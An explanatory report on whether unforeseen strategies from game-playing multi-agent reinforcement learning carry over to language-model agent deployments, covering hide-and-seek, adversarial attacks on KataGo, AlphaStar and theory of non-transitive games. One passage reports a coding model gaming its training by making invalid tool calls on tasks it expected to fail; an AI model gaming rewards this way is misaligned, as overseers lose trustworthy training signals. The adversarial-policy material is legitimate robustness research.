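# Whether surprises from game-playing multi-agent reinforcement learning carry over to language-model deployments

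## Multi-agent training, language-model deployments and the question between them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment, and a training algorithm adjusts each agent to earn more reward while also adjusting the others. Researchers have applied it mostly to games, including backgammon, Go, StarCraft and simulated playgrounds with movable blocks. Agents trained this way have repeatedly found strategies that their designers did not foresee.

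Companies now also build multi-agent systems from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents write code, search the web and send one another messages, and occasionally there are thousands of them. Researchers disagree about how much the operators of these systems can learn from the surprises seen in games. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how each kind of system learns and when it stops learning.

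### Learning from reward, and learning from a rival

An agent is a program that observes its environment, acts on it and takes in the result. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, which rates that state (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. One complete run, such as a single game, is an episode. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The designers choose the environment and the reward rule, but they don't write the strategy, which results from these updates.

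A lone agent in an unchanging environment eventually runs out of things to learn. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a Go board on which a single player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that finds it has nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, and each white stone changes the problem the black player has to solve. People have studied Go for millennia without exhausting it.

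Self-play is a common way to supply the second player. The trainer pits an agent against current or past copies of itself, so the opponent is never far too strong or far too weak, and it can learn to exploit any error the agent makes. Leibo and colleagues used the term autocurriculum for the sequence of new problems that learning agents create for one another as they adapt, without a teacher choosing the tasks.

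Suppose a courier agent earns a point for every parcel it carries out of a warehouse, and a guard agent earns a point for every parcel it stops. The courier first learns the shortest path to the front door. The guard learns to stand there, so over further episodes the courier shifts to the back door. The guard then learns to wait in the corridor that leads to both. The courier may next learn to leave one parcel in plain view near the front as bait and carry another out of the back while the guard is busy. This strategy came from the training, and the programmer, who specified the parcels, doors and points, may never have thought of it.

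Self-play does not guarantee this kind of progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other, two learners can cycle through the same strategies forever. Forgetting has a similar effect, because when an agent can no longer beat its own older versions, long-abandoned strategies can work against it again. Successful systems therefore usually train against many varied past versions as well as the newest. In games with few possible strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect the agents to approach an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Sustained novelty seems to need a very large space of strategies, as in Go or chess.

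### How a many-agent deployment works in late 2026

In a language-model deployment, language-model agents use tools to do real tasks, usually with many agents running at once in a shared system. The developer first pretrains the model behind each agent, adjusting its weights until it can predict text well across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program checks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, attribute much of the skill of current agents to targeted training of this sort.

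The updates usually stop once the model is deployed, and its weights stay fixed however many requests it handles. Developers deploy most agents this way largely because retraining takes a great deal of data and computation, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a library of their own skills. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) observe in *Learning on the Job*, an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, unless somebody has given it a place to keep notes. In the warehouse game, by contrast, each batch of defeats changed the network before it played again.

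A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because it responds to its context, the text it is currently processing. This includes instructions, the conversation so far, files it has opened and messages from other agents. Many operators add an external memory, which the agent writes to and later reads back into its context. In-context adaptation is a change in a fixed-weight model's behaviour caused by what is in its context.

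There are exceptions to the rule that a deployed model's weights stay frozen. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects these responses, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version has fixed weights, but a new one may replace it the same day.

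Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. Reid and colleagues divide this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model produces a plan and proposes an action, the harness carries out the action, and the outcome goes back into the model's context for the next round. The scaffold supplies the tools and memory that let an agent run programs, edit files, look things up or operate a computer's screen.

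Reid and colleagues call two such agents running side by side a multi-agent system only if they can affect what each other does or knows, for example through direct messages or a file that both can edit. Copies of one model count as separate agents because each has its own context and can act independently.

The most common designed arrangement has one agent in charge. In OpenAI's developer tools, a root agent, often called an orchestrator elsewhere, splits a task and starts subagents to work on the parts in parallel. Every subagent runs the same model with the same tools but keeps its own context, and it can start subagents of its own. By default, three can be active at once, but customers can raise that limit and there is no fixed maximum. OpenAI says ChatGPT's "ultra" setting works this way too, so people may use an orchestrator without knowing it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*,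 a guide to its coding product Claude Code, describes both this arrangement and a looser one. Ordinary subagents in Claude Code report only to the session that launched them, while members of an "agent team" message one another directly and can share a task list under a lead agent. Anthropic labels the teams experimental and turns them off by default.

Agents can also interact as peers, with no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such trials. In one, 45 agents searched for software flaws, each on its own virtual machine, and coordinated through a shared forum. In others, groups of agents built a computer game in a common code repository, or set prices as competing sellers in a simulated market. A peer has to deal with other agents that may have been given different goals, whereas a subagent receives a task with defined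 inputs and outputs from its orchestrator.

Arrangements like these are less common in business than product pages might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a snapshot of mid-2026, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, with coding the main exception. Agents working for different people in one company can still interact unintentionally through a shared document, calendar or codebase. When agents from different organisations interact, no single operator governs all of them.

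Research laboratories work on a much larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, and the agents proved that the equations for smoothly flowing fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running concurrently. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on that problem. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and communicate within their own group. Staff used another AI tool, Codex, to gather useful results from each group and pass them to others, and they moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available during the effort. This was an internal research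 run on an unreleased model, so it shows what a laboratory can assemble but is a poor guide to the typical customer's setup.

### The question, and what counts as a surprise

Agents trained against one another in games found strategies that nobody had planned. The question is whether this finding carries over, meaning that it also holds in language-model deployments. This differs from transfer learning, in which a model uses skills learned on one task to help with another. The finding could carry over even if a language model were useless at hide-and-seek.

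In this report, a surprise is behaviour that the people who built or ran a system did not foresee in its specific form. The form matters because an engineer may be quite sure that a learning agent will exploit some flaw in a simulator without knowing which flaw, or what the agent will do with it.

Anyone who has run complicated software would expect some surprises from a deployment of thousands of agents with tools, even without knowing about self-play. The game results are informative only if they give us reason to think unforeseen strategies are more likely than they would otherwise seem, or help identify the conditions that produce them. Whether they do may depend on the kind of surprise, and at least three kinds deserve separate treatment.

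A specification exploit earns reward through a flaw in the environment or the reward rule, against the designer's intent, and it needs no opponent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines such gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. For instance, when Jackson and colleagues at Cursor trained the Composer model, they at first discarded any example in which it made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. They fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

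In other surprises, the agent finds a new strategy within the rules, like the courier's bait, that the designer would accept as fair play but had not thought of. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by self-play, gives up pieces for positional advantage in ways that surprised human players, and Leibo and colleagues noted that by 2019 its example was affecting professional chess. Some surprises could reasonably count as either an exploit or a strategy. In the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), for example, agents learned to ride on boxes, which the simulated physics permitted but the researchers had not expected.

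Some surprises are hidden weaknesses in the losing system, which performs well in every test its makers think of until an opponent steers it into a situation it handles badly. Researchers look for such situations by training an adversarial policy, an agent whose only goal is to beat one fixed opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such agents against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97% of the games. The agents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and win with it unaided, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. Only the attacker learns during this kind of attack, while the victim's weights stay fixed, as a deployed language model's ordinarily do.

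### Where the two sides start

Sceptics point out that the games were narrow worlds with simple rewards, often plus or minus one for winning or losing, whereas a language-model agent is trained on human writing and follows instructions in ordinary language. They add that many of the celebrated surprises were exploits of a general kind that researchers already expected. On this view, another example from a simulator is little evidence of how an agent will behave in an office.

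Others think the narrowness of the games is irrelevant. They argue that both games and deployments involve open-ended optimization against agents or people who adapt to what a system does, and that those agents and people have far more possible moves in a deployment than on a board or in a playground. Anthropic raises a related worry that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound across a group into outcomes nobody wanted.

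## What happened in the games and what surprised the researchers

Sceptics who call the celebrated surprises exploits of a flawed simulator are partly right about hide-and-seek and mostly wrong about Go. Whether odd behaviour was a bug, a clever move or a blind spot in the loser often depends on a small rule, so the reader needs to know each game's rules in some detail. It also helps to know what the researchers expected, which retellings tend to leave out.

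### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues built their game in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a square arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can push the boxes and ramps and lock them in place so that the other team can't move them. Each game lasts 240 steps, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects.

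After that head start, the hiders receive a reward of +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite, and all members of a team share the same reward. The only other signal is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. OpenAI emphasises that nothing in this scheme rewards an agent for touching a box or a ramp. Agents would learn to use objects only if objects helped them hide or seek.

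At first the agents moved around aimlessly, then they learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes and walls. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in. After only another 10 million games, the hiders countered by using their head start to push the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

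None of this surprised the team much. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, and Baker and colleagues wrote that they had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. But after roughly another 270 million games, at about 380 million in total, seekers began moving a box next to a locked ramp, walking up the ramp onto the box, and riding the box across the arena until they could look down into the fort. The researchers named this box surfing. By about 458 million games, the hiders had countered it by locking every box before the seekers could move.

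In box surfing, an agent climbs onto a box, holds on to it, and moves itself and the box along together. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out. It worked in the simulator because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program applied that force whether or not the agent was standing on the ground. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that, according to Baker, box surfing had probably surprised the team more than anything else.

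Box surfing can count as either an exploit or a strategy. The reward rule worked as intended, since the surfing seekers found the hiders, and they did so by using objects, as the researchers had hoped. But surfing was possible only because of a shortcut in the code that no real arena would have. The hiders responded by locking the boxes, which doesn't depend on strange physics, though they would have had little reason to learn to do this without surfing.

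Other behaviour in the same arena was clearly a specification exploit. Benson writes that hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. The technology site Packt Hub relayed OpenAI's list of surprises, which also included seekers that used a ramp and a wall to launch themselves into the air, and hiders that took a box and kept running. The hiders ran endlessly when nothing discouraged agents from leaving the play area, and a penalty for leaving stopped this. OpenAI remarks that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. So the team expected exploits in general, as might anyone who had read the examples researchers were publishing well before 2019, but didn't foresee these particular ones.

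#### How much the result depended on the set-up

The later phases depended on varied arenas and large-scale training. Baker and colleagues varied the arena from game to game, and when they reduced this randomization, fewer of the six phases appeared. Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the weights, also mattered. Runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the number of games allotted to them. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches mostly shortened training. The full run played around 4,000 games in parallel for five days. A laboratory that had a smaller budget, or that stopped training once ramp defence was established, would have reported only four phases and missed the surprising behaviour that came later.

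People often cite hide-and-seek as an example of open-ended learning, but the researchers described its space of strategies as bounded. They thought the game as built was unlikely to produce more than the six strategies they had seen, although they had wrongly thought they had reached the end once before.

OpenAI ran a comparison that helps show whether the rivalry between the teams caused the tool use or whether any persistent learner would have found it. Instead of playing hide-and-seek, some agents earned reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited, a method known as count-based exploration. They pushed objects around without evident purpose, and as the researchers gave them more information about the arena to explore, their interactions with the objects became less meaningful. This supports the idea that opponents supply useful problems, but the comparison doesn't isolate the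 effect of opponents, because these agents also lost the hide-and-seek reward.

The researchers then tested whether the agents' skills were good for anything else. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and compared them with agents that started from random weights and with agents pretrained by count-based exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks:

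- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in the right order
- moving boxes to marked positions.

They did slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at counting objects. At building a shelter around a target, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up no better, even though they had built forts for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI blames skill representations that were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune".

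Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that such work might aim to imitate either the way evolution fits an animal to one niche or an animal's ability to solve a problem it has never met. The transfer results look more like adaptation to a niche. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense asked whether any of this was surprising after what agents had already done in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft.

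### The attack on KataGo

Go has no physics engine to exploit. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo learned Go by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure checks possible continuations before each move. The usual measure of search is visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

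The researchers trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves the network favoured, as anyone with a copy of the program can. The attacker started from random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then strong ones with more and more search. The researchers wanted an attacker that could beat KataGo but would lose to a human whom KataGo could beat, because that would show it was winning through a specific weakness and not by being better at Go.

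A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker first learned to exploit this. Under the scoring rules that KataGo's developers had trained and configured it to use, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, even ones both sides would regard as hopeless. The attacker scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's large territory and kept a small corner free of KataGo's stones. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early. The attacker then passed too and won on the count. It won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

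That win was arguably a technicality. The researchers patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the whole procedure against the patched program. The second attacker, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, found a much more serious weakness.

#### How the cyclic attack works

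The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it, as a good player would. The surrounding stones eventually form a closed ring. The attacker then gradually builds a second, looser ring around the outside and fills in the empty points next to KataGo's ring until it can capture the whole ring at once. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

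A strong Go player on the team analyzed one such game move by move. The attacker played badly from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker set up the inner stones from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74, taking more than a hundred moves to complete it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. It didn't play that move, and from then on its position was lost, although the game continued for another 109 moves. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture.

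David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, which are rare in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing a single stone in such positions so that the loop no longer closed. The change barely affected the real state of the game, but many versions of the network evaluated the position very differently.

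More thinking time helped KataGo less than one might expect. The attacker reached its 97% win rate against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from lost games, each at the last moment when KataGo could have won, and gave KataGo a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

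The attacker itself was a terrible Go player. The team put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a novice rank. A team member who was new to Go also beat it.

The team's expert, who had learned the method from the attacker's games, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would virtually never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other strong programs, some of them closed-source. Without retraining, the trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is low but more than the zero wins expected of a beginner.

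The researchers knew that KataGo must have weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but they didn't know what they were. Apparently nobody else did either. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited this weakness.

A single exploitable program would be weak evidence, but researchers have found others. Earlier work had produced adversarial policies against opponents such as simulated humanoid wrestlers, though a critic could say those opponents were not very good. Another group, working at the same time as Wang and colleagues, trained an exploiter against a private copy of AlphaZero. The exploiter won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits, a level at which it probably matched a strong professional.

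### Attempts at a defence

Wu started repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours picking positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, and started 0.08% of self-play training games from them. Over the next months the original attacker's win rate fell close to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

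Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on the original attack, tested three defences against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They considered Go a favourable place to look for a defence because the program is far stronger than people, the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and the weakness is plain enough to explain to a beginner.

One defence was Wu's own method after it had run for longer. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the end-of-2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. Wu then added examples of the newest attacks to the training, but another attacker, which favours an oversized ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

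The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve rings, which they call the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo plays as if it could take one stone back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The delay brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with this rule from the start and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attacker trained with 6% of the victim's compute and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it did less well against deeper search.

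For the next defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had not played any of the intermediate versions, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the victim's compute. The new attacker used another kind of ring. A human would find all these rings about equally easy to deal with, but what KataGo learned about one kind didn't extend reliably to the next.

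Finally, they replaced the network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which Wu had proposed might make large loops hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, until it played at roughly the level of the best humans. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They therefore consider self-play itself a likely cause, since a program that only plays an equal opponent may never have to learn about positions that such an opponent doesn't create. They didn't test this directly, and they don't rule out that a much deeper network would resist the attack.

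The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to higher levels of search. Each defence also increased the compute needed for a successful attack. Protecting a program against a fixed attack takes relatively little compute; in the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. But the finished program no longer learns, so it remains vulnerable to a new attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that keeps updating the victim during an attack might do better, as might training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents.

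*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for such weaknesses with less computation. It looks for a varied set of situations that a multi-agent policy handles badly. Training an attacker against KataGo took reinforcement learning and a great deal of tree search, whereas MADRID needs no training and does not depend on the tested agent's internal workings. This makes it easier to inspect an agent before release, but MADRID does not repair the weaknesses it finds.

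### New strategies in StarCraft and in games about sharing

The KataGo attackers won with play that was mostly weak but exploited KataGo's flaws. In other games, the new behaviour was good play that people hadn't thought of. Shogi players, for instance, generally keep their king away from the middle of the board, and a self-play program beat human opponents by moving it there.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a larger example. In StarCraft two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see everything the other is doing. At each step there are about 10^26 possible actions. The 2019 paper *AlphaStar* explains that learning from scratch had almost no chance of working in a space that large, so the developers first trained the network to imitate recordings of human games. Imitation alone produced a player better than 84%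 of ranked humans. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized the network for drifting too far from human play.

Next came self-play, in a form the developers called the league. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the league had twelve learning agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, tried to beat every opponent and played more often against those that gave them the most trouble. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their flaws. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The developers periodically reset the exploiters so they would find new lines of attack, and saved copies of all the agents as future opponents. After 44 days the league held almost 900 distinct players, and the final agents ranked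 above 99.8% of humans on the official game server.

The mix of units that AlphaStar's agents built kept changing during training, which suggests that they were moving through different strategies rather than refining one. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called the resulting play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made you wonder how much of the game professionals had really explored. This is one player's reaction, published in DeepMind's own announcement, and there is no record of what the developers had predicted. Still, it bears on the sceptics' argument that training on human material makes language models a different case. AlphaStar's play struck a professional as strange even though it began by copying humans and the developers kept steering it back towards human play.

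The league was in effect an attempt to find hidden weaknesses during training, three years before anyone exposed the one in KataGo. It showed signs of working, as the main exploiters won less often as training went on and the main agents improved against test opponents they hadn't trained with. But Vinyals and colleagues note that their evaluation didn't measure how easily a person could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, and the server chose its opponents. Another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. These matches don't show whether an attacker with millions of practice games would have done any worse against AlphaStar than the one that beat KataGo.

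In Go and StarCraft, one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied games in which players can do well or badly together. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, but removing it leaves more apples for the shooter. The agents learned to collect apples peacefully when there were plenty, and to shoot much more often when apples were scarce.

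In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey animal, and a capture brings a larger reward if both are nearby. Agents learned to hunt together more as the reward for joint captures rose. When the researchers gave agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute both results to larger networks more readily learning each game's harder skill, which was aiming at a rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack.

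The fighting over scarce apples was probably no great surprise, since the researchers put the beam in the game and varied the supply of apples to see whether fights would follow. The result matters here because the agents became aggressive without a bug or a separate reward for aggression, and because changing the rate at which apples grow back was enough to change how the agents treated each other. The opposite effects of network size in the two games would have been harder to guess from the rules.

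### Which cases needed a flawed simulator

| Case | Kind of surprise | Did it need a flaw in the simulator or the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek: forts, ramps, ramp defence | None, since the team expected these or found them unsurprising | No |
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Between exploit and new strategy | Yes, agents could push themselves along without touching the ground |
| Hide-and-seek: locking all boxes | New strategy | Only indirectly, as a reply to surfing |
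| Hide-and-seek: ramps through walls, launching off ramps | Specification exploit | Yes, faulty contact physics |
| Hide-and-seek: endless running | Specification exploit | Yes, a gap in the reward, which a penalty closed |
| KataGo: early passing | Hidden weakness | No, but it relied on a scoring rule that differs from how people usually settle a game |
| KataGo: cyclic and gift attacks | Hidden weakness | No |
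| AlphaStar's unusual play | New strategy | No |
| Gathering and Wolfpack | New strategy, only partly a surprise | No |

Box surfing, the most famous surprise of the group, is also one of those that depended most on a programmer's shortcut. The sceptics would have a good case that better simulators would remove most of the trouble if hide-and-seek were the only evidence, but the Go results don't fit that account. Nobody could have prevented the cyclic attack by fixing the board, because the fault was in what KataGo had learned. The fault was discovered only when somebody trained an opponent to look for it, and it remained after several serious attempts to train it away.

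## Theoretical arguments for and against a common mechanism

The attacks on KataGo worked because the attacker kept learning after KataGo had stopped. Whether something similar can happen in a language-model deployment depends largely on which of its parts adapt, how fast, and how strongly.

### The shared-structure argument

No single work sets out the whole case for carry-over, so this section reconstructs it, taking most of the premises from research on learning in games.

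1. When several agents learn together, the best strategy for each depends on what the others currently do, so each agent's problem changes whenever another agent changes.
2. This keeps pushing agents into unfamiliar situations, where they sometimes find strategies that their designers did not foresee.
3. Tests against a fixed set of opponents or tasks cover the situations that the testers thought of. An adaptive counterpart, meaning another agent or person who changes behaviour in response to what a system does, creates different situations and favours those in which the system fails.
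4. Language-model deployments contain adaptive counterparts, such as attackers, customers and other companies' agents, as well as processes that adapt the language-model agents themselves.
5. Deployments will therefore produce surprises of the kinds seen in games, and more of them than fixed tests suggest.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion still wrong, because a process can be present in a deployment but too weak to produce anything new.

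### Why each agent's problem keeps moving

Write θ_i for the weights of agent i, θ_−i for the weights of all the other agents, and J_i for agent i's expected return, the total reward it collects in an average episode. In the simplest form of training, each update moves the agent's weights a small step in the direction that raises its own return fastest:

θ_i ← θ_i + α ∂J_i(θ_i, θ_−i)/∂θ_i

Here α is the step size, and the derivative, or gradient, gives the step's direction. The calculation treats θ_−i as constant, but the other agents are also updating their parameters, and each update changes J_i as a function of θ_i. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, call such an environment non-stationary. They note that standard single-agent training methods assume a stationary environment and often fail when other agents are learning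 too.

The courier and guard in the warehouse show how this affects a training update. Suppose the courier scores one point whenever the two choose different doors. If the courier uses the front door with probability x and the guard watches it with probability y, the courier's expected score is x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, and its gradient with respect to x is 1 − 2y. When the guard watches the front door 80% of the time, the gradient is −0.6 and training moves the courier towards the back door. Once the guard has followed, watching the front only 20% of the time, the gradient is +0.6 and the same rule moves the courier back towards the front door.

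Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The courier tries only to do what currently works best, but it meets new situations because what works keeps changing.

An opponent that keeps changing its strategy is not enough to produce new behavior. A courier that can only choose a door, for example, will never leave a parcel as bait. Leibo and colleagues therefore distinguish choosing a strategy from learning to carry it out through a sequence of small actions. When a rival's change of strategy forces an agent to learn a new sequence, the agent may leave a solution that no small adjustment could improve and find a better one. This requires many possible actions. An agent that can write programs and send messages certainly has them, so in this respect deployments resemble hide-and-seek more than rock-paper-scissors.

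### What a record of wins leaves out

The claim about fixed tests has a mathematical basis in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v beats agent w and negative when it loses. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the result is the difference between ratings: φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). An agent that does better against one opponent therefore does better against all of them, so any opponent can serve as a test. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game of this form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

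For example, suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a cycle adds 0.3 to A's margin against B, B's against C, and C's against A. Then A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.1, although A has the highest rating and C the lowest. A tester who had only A and B would conclude that A was simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to lose to everyone could still belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. The amateur who beat the KataGo attacker completed such a cycle, because KataGo beats amateurs and the attacker beats KataGo. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) concludes that results against a single type of opponent cannot establish how strong a strategy is.

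Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof depends on how much information players can exchange through their moves before the result is settled. Two players can in effect identify themselves by where they put their early stones, then play out whatever result the cycle requires for that pair. Each Go player can send at least 1,000 bits this way using only half the board. Even noughts and crosses allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

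Sceptics can find support in the same paper. Strategies built like this are contrived and weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink rapidly as play approaches the highest level. This gives games the shape of a spinning top, with a few terrible strategies at the bottom, a wide middle full of cycles, and a narrow tip. They found this shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found it in records of games played online. If deployments have the same shape, strange defeats should become rarer as models improve.

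KataGo is an awkward case for that argument, since it was far stronger than any human and still lost to a beginner's trick. A program can apparently beat every ordinary opponent and still be far from optimal play. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training can produce weak, exploitable strategies that beat the opponents chosen for it, and they mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

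These theorems are also of limited use to either side, because they concern two players with equal options and opposed interests, and an orchestrator and its subagents are not opponents. Leibo and colleagues do describe how solving one problem can create another in groups that have reason to cooperate. A community that overuses a shared pasture can appoint people to punish offenders, but then everyone would prefer that somebody else do the punishing. By extension, an operator who assigns one agent to stop the rest from exceeding a computing budget must then make sure that agent does its job. This is a reason to expect new problems, but it doesn't show how often they will come up.

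### How search makes a rare failure common

A hypothetical example shows how testing differs from attack. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 situations and a tester draws situations at random. The chance that n tests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. With 1,000 tests, that chance is about 9.5%, so the tester will most likely see no failures. The tester could then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is thirty times the real rate. An opponent who makes 50,000 tries has about a 99.3% chance of finding a failure, even by choosing situations at random.

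This opponent needed only persistence to find the failure. Fifty thousand ordinary customers would be just as likely to encounter it, about five times in total on average. But a customer who encounters it usually moves on, whereas an opponent who can recreate the situation can exploit it every time. The failure rate in that opponent's dealings with the system then rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

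Guidance makes the search much faster. If a failure requires four particular choices, each from ten options, a blind guesser has to get all four right at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average. If the system's response reveals when each choice is right, 40 tries are always enough. The KataGo attackers had this kind of guidance from the victim's own network and from weaker versions of it.

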